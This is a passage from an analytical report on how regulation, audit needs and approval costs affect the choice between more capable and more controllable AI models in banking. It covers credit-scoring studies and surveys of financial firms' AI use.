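The formula becomes less reliable over longer periods. It gives a gap of 70 points after five years, but nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) also argues that every benchmark reflects the era in which it was made, so a single set should not be used to measure all past models. A 21-point gap in 2028 may therefore reflect different abilities from a 21-point gap today.

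### Why a lower index score need not mean more errors

A frozen model that sorts 97% of alerts correctly in its first month will still sort 97% correctly in month 18 if the alerts stay similar. The bank gives up only the improvement that a newer model would have brought, and on an easy task there may be little left to improve.

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, gives a way to estimate this. It places the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions on the same scale. The Progress Index is an estimate of this kind, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

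P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a sets how quickly the chance rises with ability.

The same gap in ability can matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how difficult the task is. Suppose that a is 0.1 and a newer model's ability is 21 points higher than the frozen model's. On an easy task, with a difficulty 60 points below the frozen model's ability, the frozen model is right 99.75% of the time and the newer one 99.97%, so the frozen model makes about 22 more errors in 10,000 cases. On a task whose difficulty equals the frozen model's ability, the frozen model is right 50% of the time and the newer one 89%, so the frozen model makes about 3,900 more errors in 10,000 cases.

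Amazon's table shows the same thing with real models. A bank that had frozen GPT-5.5 when it came out in April 2026 would now be 2 points behind GPT-6 Astra on software engineering, 21 points behind on workflow automation and 62 points behind on scientific research.

### Extra errors in 10,000 alerts

The two gates in *DFAH-Bench* give an idea of what a large gap in accuracy would mean for a bank. Suppose the bank had two models for sorting alerts, each matching a different gate in accuracy and repeatability.

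| In 10,000 alerts | General model | Restricted model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 1,740 | 4,550 | 2,810 more |
| Decisions that disagree between repeats, on average | 690 | 130 | 560 fewer |

The bank would make about five more wrong decisions for every inconsistent decision it avoided. This is an extreme case, because a bank would probably reject a model that was wrong almost half the time.

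The harm also depends on the type of error. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 alerts lacked an important piece of evidence and the other 9,000 were harmless. At the rates in the gate test, the restricted model would wrongly close about 333 of the 1,000, and the general model about 56. The restricted model would also send about 3,360 harmless alerts to staff, who would need 1,680 hours to review them at half an hour each. The wrongly closed alerts would be worse for the bank, because the next person to look at them might be an examiner.

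Inconsistent answers are partly the same problem as wrong ones. If an alert has one right answer, a model that sometimes closes it and sometimes escalates it is wrong some of the time, and its accuracy score already includes those errors. At the rate that Xin and colleagues measured on math problems, 250 of 10,000 alerts would get a different decision on a busy server than on a quiet one. Each of those alerts would get the wrong decision on one of the two servers, so each server would make an average of 125 wrong decisions. Deterministic software would make the decisions repeatable, but about 125 would probably still be wrong.

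Inconsistency causes some harm that an accuracy score doesn't measure. Two customers with identical files may get different treatment, and the bank may be unable to reproduce a decision that an examiner questions. These harms could outweigh a small loss of accuracy. If a well-tuned small model were only one percentage point less accurate than a hosted one, it would make 100 more errors in 10,000 alerts. A bank that has to defend each decision might accept those errors to avoid 250 decisions that depend on how busy a server was.

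## Economic studies of rules that favor simple models

Credit scoring is where economists have longest studied the choice between stronger models and models that are easier to check. In a study of about 300,000 US borrowers, both the lender and the regulator did worse when the lender could use only a very simple model. The regulator got better results by allowing complex models and testing them for the specific harm it feared. Other evidence suggests that a carefully built transparent model can perform nearly as well as a complex one, so the loss from requiring transparency may be small. Even where the complex model is clearly better, the cost of getting it approved can lead a firm to choose the weaker one.

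### A regulator with a partial view

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, describe a game between a lender and a regulator. The lender knows its scoring model completely, but the regulator can examine only a simplified description of it. Their aims also differ. The lender might want the most accurate score on average, while the regulator cares most about losses in a recession.

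The regulator moves first and chooses between two kinds of rule. It can restrict the lender to simple models that use only a few variables, which the regulator can understand completely. Or it can allow any model and set conditions on the description, a linear regression of the model's scores on a few variables. For example, it might require that a past default lower the score by a certain amount on average. The lender then picks the most accurate model that meets the conditions. It has to follow the regulator on the variables in the description, but it decides everything else.

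Either rule costs the regulator something. A simple model ignores useful information, and a complex one can serve the lender's interests in ways that the description does not reveal. When the two sides disagree about the right score for an applicant, the regulator does better by allowing complex models if

min_b E[(f − f* − b·x)²] < min_b E[(f* − b·x)²]

Here f is the lender's preferred score, f* is the regulator's, x is the set of variables in the description, b is their weights, and E is the average over applicants. The left side is the part of the disagreement that the description misses, and the right side is the part of the regulator's ideal score that a simple model misses.

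The paper illustrates this with home-equity credit lines, which are loans secured on a house. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the regulator can check only how a score uses past defaults. In the lender's data, applicants with a credit line are on average 2 percentage points more likely to repay than those without. The regulator worries about a recession, in which applicants with a credit line would be 4 points less likely to repay, so the lender and regulator disagree by 6 points. They agree that the effect of a credit line is 10 points worse for applicants with a past default than for other applicants. Half of all applicants have a past default, and they are as likely as the others to have a credit line.

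With a complex model, the regulator's loss is 6² = 36, measured in squared points and omitting a factor common to both sides. A simple model based only on past defaults ignores credit lines, which raises the loss to 4² + 10²/4 = 41, so the regulator should allow the complex model. If the lender's figure were 3 points instead of 2, the loss from the disagreement would be 49 and the regulator should insist on the simple model. It should also insist on the simple model if a credit line had the same effect for everyone, because the simple model's loss would then be only 16. Restricting lenders to simple models is therefore inefficient when the conflict is limited and the best model is complex, but it is the better rule when the conflict is large or a simple model loses little.

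The regulator could also examine how the score uses credit lines, rather than how it uses past defaults. It could then correct the whole 6-point disagreement and would lose nothing by allowing the complex model. Blattner and colleagues call this a targeted explainer, because it covers the variables on which the two sides disagree. Many standard tools instead describe the variables that most affect the model's scores on average.

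Sometimes the regulator agrees with the lender about each applicant's risk but cares about a different group of applicants. A fully flexible model then creates no conflict between them, because it can be accurate for every group at once. A simple model has to give up accuracy for some groups to gain it for others, so restricting lenders to simple models would create a conflict.

### Results from US credit records

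The researchers tested the theory on the credit records of about 300,000 people who had opened a credit card in 2012. Both models predicted who would repay over the next two years. The simple model was a linear regression on five variables. The complex model used 518 variables and boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

In the first test, the regulator wanted smaller differences in scores between ethnic or racial minorities and other applicants. Neither model used minority status as an input. The lender approved everyone whose predicted chance of repaying was at least 85%. The table gives the results on records set aside for testing.

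| Model and rule | Approval gap (percentage points) | Prediction error (mean squared error) |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no rule | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, general check | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted check | 0.0 | 0.1031 |
| Five variables, lender's choice of weights | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Five variables, regulator's choice of weights | 1.0 | 0.1142 |

For comparison, predicting the average repayment rate for everyone would give an error of about 0.13. The general check covered the five variables that best predict repayment, including the share of a person's accounts that had ever been overdue. The targeted check covered the five that best predict minority status, including the person's average credit card limit. With the targeted check, the complex model almost eliminated the approval gap and was still more accurate than either simple model.

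In the second test, the regulator cared only about a recession. With a targeted check, the complex model approved 63.5% of the people who would default in the recession, compared with 67.7% for the regulator's preferred simple model. It also approved more of those who would repay (93.7% against 92.0%), and it did better on both measures in good times. However, the researchers created the recession artificially, by adding 50,000 people whose card applications had recently been rejected and assuming that all of them would default in a recession and repay otherwise.

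Five variables is a severe limit, and it accounts for most of the difference in accuracy. An ordinary linear model fitted to all 518 variables had an error of 0.0959, achieving 85% of the improvement from the lender's five-variable model to the unrestricted boosted trees. A commercial credit score alone had an error of 0.1031, lower than that of either five-variable model. The main results held when the researchers allowed ten or twenty variables, but the study is stronger evidence against limiting the number of variables than against linear models.

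The simulated regulator was also unusually well informed, because it set its conditions using the complex model it would have built itself from the same data. A real regulator that could build such a model would have less need for a simplified description, and one that couldn't might set the wrong conditions. The economic model also leaves out the cost of the checks.

### Accuracy against supervisory burden

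Alonso Robisco and Carbó Martínez (2022), economists at the Bank of Spain, tried to include that cost. They gave five kinds of model a score from 1 to 5 for each of three types of risk:

- The statistical score depended on how much a model's accuracy varied when they retrained it 100 times on different samples, and on how many settings someone had to tune.
- The technology score depended on the type of model and how long it took to train.
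- The conduct score, which concerns the treatment of customers, depended on how long it took to calculate SHAP values to explain the model's predictions.

The weights were based on how often regulatory documents used words related to each type of risk. For credit scoring, they were 6.41 for statistics, 3.09 for technology and 5.13 for conduct. Boosted trees scored 2 on all three, so their total risk was 2 × (6.41 + 3.09 + 5.13) = 29.26.

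They measured accuracy on a public set of 120,000 loans, using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a model ranks a random borrower who repaid as safer than a random borrower who defaulted, so guessing would score 50%. Ordinary logistic regression, the traditional method, scored 80%.

| Model | AUC | Supervisory risk for credit scoring |
|---|---|---|
| LASSO (logistic regression that drops weak variables) | 80.2% | 14.6 |
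| Single decision tree | 80.4% | 27.5 |
| Random forest (an average of many trees) | 84.2% | 38.8 |
| Boosted trees | 85.3% | 29.3 |
| Neural network | 81.7% | 56.5 |

Boosted trees had twice the risk of the simplest model and an AUC five points higher. The neural network had more risk and a lower AUC than boosted trees, so a lender would gain nothing from its extra complexity. *Machine learning in credit risk*, an earlier version of the research, reviewed other studies and found gains of up to 20% over traditional models.

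The single decision tree is easy to read, but its accuracy varied the most of any model between retrainings, five times as much as that of boosted trees. A bank that retrains its model regularly may therefore get less consistent results from a transparent model than from a complex one.

The risk scores are a rough guide to the work a supervisor would have to do. The number of words regulators write about a subject does not measure the effort of complying, and SHAP values can be quick to compute but still misleading. The method also does not specify how much added risk a gain in accuracy would justify. It can rule out the neural network, but it cannot determine whether five points of AUC are worth twice the supervisory risk.

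### Whether there is a trade-off at all

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, disputes the assumption behind both studies. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She argues that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on structured data (tables of meaningful variables) that have been well prepared. When her team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions more than changing the method would have.

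Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. She reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, is just as accurate. COMPAS uses more than 130 facts about each person. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of questionnaires (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) contain at least one error, compared with 2% for a model that needs two facts. Two people with identical histories can then get different scores even if the model is deterministic. Each error probably matters less when the model uses 130 facts, but it is harder to notice.

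Rudin also objects to explaining a complex model after the fact. If a simplified explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user cannot tell which. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) repeats this concern and concludes that models interpretable by design are often preferable for high-stakes decisions based on tabular data.

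This objection matters less for the regulator in the credit study, who uses the description to limit how a model behaves on average and so doesn't need it to be right about each applicant. But US lenders must also give rejected applicants the specific main reasons for the decision, and an explanation that is wrong one time in ten would be a serious problem for that purpose.

The two credit studies found different accuracy gaps between linear models and boosted trees. In the US records, the AUC was 86.0% for the linear model with all 518 variables and 86.7% for boosted trees, which supports Rudin. On the public loan data, the gap between LASSO and boosted trees was about five points. The gaps probably differ because the US records already contained useful summaries, such as the share of accounts ever overdue, while the public data had only 11 basic variables for each borrower and the squares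 of those variables. Rudin would probably reply that better variables could close the gap, but nobody tested that on these loans. A linear model with 518 variables is too large for a person to take in, so it is transparent only in the sense that anyone can recalculate its scores.

Newer methods try to combine transparency with accuracy. A generalized additive model (GAM) calculates a separate contribution for each variable, or for a pair of variables, and adds them up:

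f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃, x₄) + …

A lender can plot each contribution as a curve to see, for example, how the score changes with income. According to *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025), a modern GAM called the explainable boosting machine is competitive with other methods on tabular data. The paper also notes that equally accurate GAMs can have noticeably different curves. The reasons an applicant receives may therefore depend on which GAM the lender happened to choose.

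*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real-world datasets. Explainable boosting machines were among the best at predicting quantities, but there was no such predictable ranking for sorting cases into categories, a task closer to approving or refusing a loan. Methods that search for the smallest possible model took significantly longer to train. Because the study compared interpretable methods with each other, it is more useful for choosing one than for deciding whether they match complex models.

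The clearest evidence against Rudin comes from *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), which finds that GAMs remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but lose accuracy when the result depends on many variables acting together. A GAM could learn that frequent cash deposits are normal for a restaurant and unusual for a dental practice, because this involves only two variables. It would do worse if the deposits were suspicious only when combined with the owner's travel, a recent change of supplier and a new account at another bank.

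### When approval costs decide the choice

A firm may choose a weaker model even if the rules allow a stronger one, because the stronger one costs more to get approved. Suppose a lender receives 50,000 applications a year. The stronger of two models makes one more correct decision in every 100, and each correct decision is worth $1,000 to the lender. The stronger model therefore gains $500,000 a year, but getting it approved costs $800,000 more. The lender should choose it if

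p × G × (T − d) > K

where p is the chance of approval, G is the yearly gain, T is how many years the lender can use the model before it needs a new approval, d is the extra delay in years, and K is the extra cost of approval, which the lender pays even if the regulator refuses.

| Situation | Expected gain | Better choice for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Certain approval, no extra delay, two years of use | $1,000,000 | Stronger model |
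| Approval takes six months longer | $750,000 | Weaker model |
| Chance of approval is 75% | $750,000 | Weaker model |
| New approval needed after one year | $500,000 | Weaker model |
| Lender receives only 30,000 applications a year | $600,000 | Weaker model |

Each row after the first changes one thing. The lender chooses the weaker model when the extra delay exceeds about five months, the chance of approval falls below 80%, or the lender has fewer than 40,000 applications a year. Approval costs the same for lenders of any size, so the cost discourages small lenders most.

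Regulation explains only some of these choices, because a careful lender would test a complex model more thoroughly even if no regulator required it. If $300,000 of the extra cost is testing that the lender would do anyway, then without regulation the stronger model would be worthwhile for any lender with more than 15,000 applications a year. Regulation therefore changes the decision only for lenders with between 15,000 and 40,000 applications, who would otherwise choose the stronger model.

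The lender's choice may also be wrong for society, because the lender ignores what its mistakes cost applicants. With 30,000 applications a year, the stronger model would prevent 600 mistakes in two years. If each mistake also cost an applicant $500, the total benefit would be $900,000, which is more than the cost of approval. But the approval process may catch a faulty model, and this example doesn't include that benefit.

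In practice, supervisory approval seems to matter when European banks choose capital models. Under the internal ratings-based approach, banks need a supervisor's approval to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. *On the risk-adjusted performance of machine learning models in credit default prediction*, a note by Bank of Spain economists, cites an international survey of 60 institutions. The share using machine learning for regulatory capital fell from 20% in 2018 to 10% in 2019, while 37% had it fully in use for credit scoring. One reason institutions gave for dropping it was that "regulatory models have to be simple".

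In *Understanding the performance of machine learning models to predict credit default*, the same economists used data from a large Spanish bank and estimated that replacing LASSO with boosted trees could cut the capital requirement by 12.4% to 17%. For a large bank, that saving would probably exceed any plausible cost of preparing an application. Banks are more likely to be deterred by doubt about whether the supervisor would approve the model. This fits an industry submission to the European Banking Authority (EBA). According to EBA's *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models*, banks already used machine learning for steps that needed no approval, such as selecting variables, and wanted clear criteria for the steps that did. Hurlin and Pérignon, in *Machine Learning and IRB Capital Requirements*, also found that banks rarely used machine learning for regulatory purposes,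 though they expected this might change.

### What carries over to language models

The case for targeted checks also applies to language models. A bank saves staff time by closing money-laundering alerts, but its supervisor worries about missed crimes, so the supervisor could focus on the alerts the bank has most reason to close, such as those about profitable customers. It could record a few facts about each case, such as the number of deposits and the type of business, and check how the model's decisions vary with them. This requires only the model's decisions, so it would work with a hosted model.

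The theory assumes, however, that the lender's model is a fixed function that gives each applicant one score. Until they are retrained, boosted trees behave this way almost as reliably as a five-variable regression, so the models in the credit studies differ in complexity but very little in repeatability. A language model may give the same customer different answers on different runs, and its provider may replace it after the regulator has checked it. The studies therefore cannot show how much accuracy a bank should give up to get the same output on every run or a model version that doesn't change.

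Rudin limits her main claim to structured data. A transparent model might do well with the dates and amounts of the restaurant's deposits, but someone still has to read the customer's file and judge whether the owner's explanation is believable. No study described here tested an interpretable model on that kind of work.

The approval calculation carries over most directly, because hosted models are available for only a short time. Suppose the lender in the example used a hosted model that was available for 14 months, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 was, and spent the first three on approval. The lender would use the model for 11 months and gain about $458,000, well below the $800,000 cost. If the lender instead kept a self-hosted model for four years, with the same three months for approval, it would gain $937,500 even with half the accuracy advantage. The lender would then choose the less capable model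 because it lasts longer, even if both were equally transparent and repeatable. If the regulator instead let the lender rerun an agreed set of tests on each new version, at an extra cost of $300,000, each later version of the hosted model would pay for itself.

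## What surveys and cases show about deployers' choices

Surveys of financial firms, mostly in Britain and the EU, show that most use large general-purpose models somewhere, and that British firms increasingly rely on outside suppliers for their most important AI systems. Firms manage the risk mainly by restricting what generative AI may do. Regulation adds to their caution, but the surveys do not establish that it makes firms choose a weaker model for the same task. In theory, a costly approval process could lead a lender to choose a weaker model that it can keep for longer.

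### British firms in 2024

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat their customers, regularly survey the use of AI in finance. Their 2024 survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, received responses from 118 firms, including 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks.

Foundation models (large general-purpose models, such as language models) made up 17% of the firms' AI uses. Boosted trees were the most common type of model, at 32%.

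Firms also rated the materiality of each use, meaning its impact on the business. They could consider the number of customers affected, the sums involved and how much a decision depended on the model. They gave a high rating to 12% of foundation model uses and 16% of all uses, which implies about 17% of uses without foundation models. In 2024, then, foundation model uses were only slightly less likely than other uses to be rated high.

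Outside suppliers did most of the development or deployment for a third of all uses. In risk and compliance, which usually handles money-laundering alerts, the share was 64%. If fear of examiners made firms keep their models in-house, that share should have been especially low.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a third-party system doesn't have to contain a hosted language model. A bank that buys a small, fixed program for scoring alerts has a third-party system, while a bank whose staff build an application on OpenAI's models could count it as internal. The survey therefore measures reliance on suppliers better than the choice between stronger models and more controllable ones.

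### What changed by 2026

The Bank of England and FCA published the next edition, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on October 26, 2026. The table's 2026 figures come from DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) and Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026).

| Measure | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
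| Firms that responded | 118 | 196 |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Share of AI systems that are foundation models (2024) or generative AI (2026) | 17% | 56% |
| Share of systems from third parties | 33% | 39% |
| Share of systems with high materiality | 16% | 7% |
| Third-party share of high-materiality systems | 35% | 53% |

In 2024, third-party systems were about as likely as in-house ones to have high materiality. By 2026, they were about 1.8 times as likely (roughly 9.5% compared with 5.4%). The total number of high-materiality systems also rose, so the number from third parties must have grown by at least half. Some of that growth came from more firms responding in 2026, but this would not explain why third parties' share of high-materiality systems increased.

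Firms accepted this even though they understood the suppliers' systems less well. According to Wraight, only 24% reported deep knowledge of their third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves, and 81% relied on assurances and contracts from the supplier. A bank in that position could give an examiner its supplier's documents and its own test results, but might not be able to explain much about how the model works.

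Generative AI made up 56% of all systems, but most of it did fairly unimportant work. Across all systems, 7% had high materiality, so at most one generative system in eight did. The overall share had fallen from 16%, probably because firms added many minor tools. The most common AI agents were for office productivity and coding.

A few large firms strongly influence these percentages, because the ten firms with the most systems accounted for 43% of the total. If one of them counted every coding assistant separately, it could raise the share of generative AI without changing how it makes decisions. Participation was also voluntary, as the law firm Burges Salmon (2026) noted when the survey opened. The regulators warned against comparing editions directly, because the respondents and scope differed.

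### Strong models with limited authority

Of the 196 British firms, 105 answered detailed questions about agents. Eighty percent had deployed agents, but only 2% had any with broad autonomy, according to DIGIT. Agents supported human decisions at 80% of the firms and carried out actions within fixed rules at 46%. No more than 9% expected to use them within a year for sensitive work such as executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers.

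FNBO, the Omaha bank whose staff use agents to research money-laundering alerts, fits this pattern. A bank can let an agent collect the restaurant owner's transactions and draft a summary while an analyst decides whether to close the alert. The analyst can then explain the decision, and the bank can keep using the stronger model.

European insurers are similarly cautious. The EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, received responses from 347 insurers in 25 countries for its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026). Nearly two-thirds were using generative AI, but most were still at the proof-of-concept stage, according to the agency's announcement (EIOPA, 2026). Internal work, such as extracting data from invoices and medical reports, made up 64% of uses.

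The insurers tended to buy standard products for general office work. For core processes, they preferred to build their own applications on top of third-party or open-source models, according to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026). This lets them control the application and its data without training a model.

Most of the insurers were evidently not making narrow models of their own. Only 21% fine-tuned models on their own data, while 38% had the software look up relevant documents and add them to each request. Another 27% did neither and used the models as supplied. The survey found 957 uses of generative AI, 84 of which involved agents.

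Insurers mainly met the need for an audit trail by keeping records. *Generative AI EU Market Survey* (Mitton and Smith, 2026) lists prompt and output logs, consistency checks, and documentation among the controls insurers used. All of these work with a hosted model, but none would let an insurer rerun the model after the provider retires it.

Deployers may give narrow AI products more authority to act on their own. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) included a survey of AI suppliers. Of the 60 that specialized in finance, 60% offered products that could act without prior human approval, compared with 44% of the 83 more general suppliers. The researchers suggest that specialists build enough rules and risk limits into their products for customers to trust them with repetitive work, such as sorting alerts.

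The gap could partly be chance, since there are so few suppliers. The figures also describe what suppliers offer rather than what banks switch on. A specialist's product may run on a large hosted model, in which case the customer has a narrow application but not a narrow or frozen model.

### Thirteen banks and their reasons

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, asked 13 banks in nine countries about the AI they use for credit scoring and fraud detection. It met with each bank for three to four hours between May and August 2025. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) presents anonymized results based on information the banks supplied themselves.

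Ten of the banks used AI for credit scoring and ten used it for fraud detection, but none used generative AI for either. For credit scoring, they said generative AI took too long to develop, cost too much and was not trustworthy enough. They also preferred systems tailored to particular kinds of loan. Trustworthiness may include whether a bank could defend the model to a supervisor, but cost and development time would matter even without a supervisor.

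These banks may not have given up any capability. Credit scoring mostly uses tables of numbers, and boosted trees work well on such data. A bank that chose them over a language model might have chosen the more accurate model as well as the more repeatable one.

Comparing credit scoring with fraud detection gives some evidence about whether the EU's AI Act is the main obstacle to banks using generative AI. Credit scoring is on the Act's high-risk list, while most banks did not expect their fraud systems to count as high-risk. If the Act were the main obstacle, some banks might have used generative AI for fraud detection first, but none did. The sample is too small to settle the question, because even if a quarter of such banks used generative AI for fraud detection, there would be a 6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of finding none among ten.

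The clearest link between auditing and banks' choice of models is that none of the 13 banks let a model keep learning after deployment. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, write that this was to keep the models "stable and auditable". That may be their interpretation rather than what the banks said, since they are supervisors and the ECB's more detailed summary of the meetings reports the practice without the reason. They also warn against generalizing from the 13 banks to the whole sector.

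The banks usually developed their own credit and fraud models but often ran them in an outside company's cloud. They controlled the weights and could decide when to retrain, while the outside company maintained the hardware.

Two arrangements described in the workshops bear more directly on the choice between renting and owning a language model. In one, a bank hosts a language model itself, either in a private cloud or with a distant backup site. The ECB lists this emerging practice under the topic of dependence on outside providers, so supervisors seem to see it mainly as protection against a supplier's failure. In the other, a bank combines its own model with models from several outside providers to share the workload and keep operating if one fails.

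The second arrangement helps continuity but makes decisions harder to reproduce. If a bank sends the restaurant alert to whichever model is available, two similar customers may get decisions from different models. The bank would have to log which model handled each alert, as with a hosted service's fallback models.

### Who runs AI on their own machines

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 628 organizations in 151 jurisdictions, including 149 traditional financial institutions, 203 financial technology companies (fintechs) and 130 regulators. The table gives some figures on the models and infrastructure they used. Organizations could choose more than one answer.

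| Use | Traditional institutions | Fintechs | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models | 64% | 85% | 48% |
| Anthropic's models | 24% | 42% | 12% |
| Meta's models (mostly open-weight) | 20% | 20% | 17% |
| No foundation models | 9% | 2% | 24% |
| On-premises or local cloud | 35% | 16% | 20% |
| No cloud provider | 17% | 11% | 46% |

Traditional institutions were about twice as likely as fintechs to use their own premises or a local cloud. The report's summary gives 39% and 23% for the same comparison, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The researchers suggest that older institutions may still depend on older infrastructure. They also mention cost and security as possible reasons, but not audit.

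These figures do not show where each model ran. A bank that kept its customer records on its own servers and sent selected text to OpenAI would appear in both rows. But traditional institutions, which usually face the closest supervision, were no more likely than fintechs to use Meta's models. That would be odd if supervision were pushing many of them toward open-weight models. A fair test would include more developers and ask whether each firm hosted the model itself.

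Almost half of the regulators themselves used no cloud provider, although they do not have to satisfy a bank examiner about their models. This is partly because many of them had barely begun to use AI. Another plausible reason is the need to protect confidential information about the firms they supervise, a concern that would also apply to banks' customer data.

### How far rules are the obstacle

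In 2024 the Bank of England and FCA asked firms how much various factors constrained their use of AI. The table shows the main answers.

| Constraint | Large | Medium | Small | Any of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection and privacy rules | 23% | 29% | 10% | 62% |
| Resilience, cybersecurity and third-party rules | 12% | 22% | 17% | 51% |
| The FCA's Consumer Duty and conduct rules | 5% | 21% | 23% | 49% |
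| Safety, security and robustness of models | 19% | 32% | 30% | 81% |
| Lack of skilled staff | 25% | 32% | 24% | 81% |
| Transparency and explainability | 16% | 38% | 25% | 79% |

The first three rows are regulatory constraints, and the regulators classed the rest as non-regulatory. More firms reported the non-regulatory constraints, but the two categories overlap. A bank may want an explainable model because its own managers need to understand it or because an examiner will ask about it.

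More firms complained that rules were burdensome than that they were unclear. A third said data protection law imposed a high regulatory burden, and 23% said the same of the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to seek good outcomes for retail customers. Fewer firms cited a lack of clarity as a problem, with 18% citing it for intellectual property rules and 13% for the Consumer Duty.

EIOPA reported that European insurers likewise named data privacy and security, regulatory compliance and a shortage of skilled staff as their main hurdles. These answers don't show what a firm would have done without those constraints. A bank that names data protection as a large constraint may have rented the strongest model after months of paperwork, chosen a weaker one or abandoned the project.

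In the 2026 British survey, 54% of respondents chose applying model risk management principles to vendors' models as a governance difficulty, and 49% chose overseeing systems that third parties provide or influence. Yet the third-party share of important systems rose over the same two years. These difficulties evidently did not stop firms from buying, although firms might have bought more without them.

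At three roundtables in late 2025, banks and insurers described how rules can slow them down. According to the Bank of England's summary (2026), firms' risk departments approached AI cautiously, which may have delayed deployment. Possible reasons included a shortage of expertise and a wish to be able to demonstrate compliance comprehensively. Several participants said their usual approach to validation, which relies on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, would not be sustainable as generative AI spread. They wanted more testing and monitoring of results instead.

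Delay leaves a firm with a model less capable than the best available, even if it is the model the firm wanted. If a bank takes six months to approve the best model, that model will be about 7 points behind the new best one on Epoch AI's index when the bank starts using it.

The participants nevertheless supported the British framework, and several called SS1/23, the supervisory statement on model risk, pragmatic. Most saw no need yet for detailed AI rules. They spoke at meetings hosted by their supervisor, with observers from the FCA and the Treasury, so they may have held back some criticism. They did complain that differences between countries' rules raised their costs and prevented them from using the same AI system across borders.

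The strongest statement that regulation favors simple models is still in the Bank of Spain economists' note, and it concerns capital models. A bank needs a supervisor's approval for those models but not for AI that summarizes an alert, so the same pressure does not necessarily apply to that AI.

### Other reasons for self-hosting

A bank may run its own model for reasons unrelated to audit. One way to tell the reasons apart is to ask what would persuade the bank to rent a model instead.

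| Main reason for self-hosting | What the bank would probably choose | What might persuade it to rent |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | A fixed version with complete logs, for decisions that examiners review | Long availability, or rules that accept records in place of reruns |
| Data protection | The strongest model it can run privately, wherever customer data is involved | A hosted service that meets its privacy requirements |
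| National control | A domestic supplier or its own copy | A strong hosted model from a trusted country |
| Cost | Its own servers for large, steady workloads | Lower prices |
| Speed | A small model close to its own systems, for decisions needed within moments | A hosted model that responds fast enough |
| Bargaining power | Its own model as a fallback, or several suppliers | Better contract terms and an easy way to switch |

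Data protection is the explanation for deployers' choices with the most support in the surveys. British firms named it most often as a regulatory constraint in 2024, and the insurers put it among their main hurdles. At the Bank of England roundtables, firms said that compulsory data protection risk assessments slowed deployment, and that rules on where data must stay could prevent them from using a system across borders. Data protection is also a form of regulation, but it gives a bank no reason to prefer a small or frozen model, because the bank could run the largest open-weight model and replace it every month.

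National control is a growing concern in Europe. *Technology is neutral, governance is not* (Machado, 2026) describes AI as a geopolitical race that will affect the digital sovereignty of European banking. Some of the 13 banks in the ECB's workshops used an EU-based provider. This choice fits a desire for national control better than a desire for repeatable output, since a European provider can update or retire a hosted model just as an American one can. Wraight reports that the British trade body techUK argues that financial firms can be sovereign without owning their technology. techUK represents technology companies, some of which sell hosted services, so its members would benefit if banks agreed.

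Whether self-hosting saves money depends on volume. Suppose a bank can run a large open-weight model on its own server for $300,000 a year, including staff, or use a hosted model for 50 cents per alert. It would need 600,000 alerts a year to break even. At 10,000 alerts a month, the hosted model would cost $60,000 a year, so saving money could not be the bank's reason to self-host. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 18% of firms in emerging and developing economies used DeepSeek's open-weight models, against 11% in advanced economies. The researchers note that open-weight models can make AI more affordable for institutions with fewer resources. But DeepSeek also sells a hosted service, so some of these firms may have chosen DeepSeek for its price without hosting the model themselves.

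The need for speed could explain why banks choose simple models to detect fraud. The banks in the ECB's workshops used these models in real time, and a customer at a checkout cannot wait while a language model reasons at length. Speed explains less about the choice of model for credit scoring, where a lender can often take minutes or days, and it doesn't explain the choice for alerts that sit in a queue overnight.

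Bargaining power matters because a few suppliers dominate the market. In Britain the three largest accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported in 2026. Dependence on critical third parties was a high or severe concern for 40% of firms, and 63% expected it to be one in one to three years. Firms at the roundtables said contract negotiations took a long time because some AI providers were unfamiliar with the requirements on regulated firms. They also expected switching providers to become harder once AI agents were part of their core processes.

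Supervisors encourage banks to reduce this dependence. Machado wants them to rely less on cloud companies' proprietary technology and to have tested alternatives for important services. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers financial firms' technology risks, requires banks to analyze the risks before they make a new arrangement with a supplier. So regulation could lead a bank to self-host even if no rule on models favored self-hosting. If a researcher found that supervised banks self-host more often, they would still have to separate the effect of outsourcing and data rules from that of audit rules.

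### How to isolate the effect of rules

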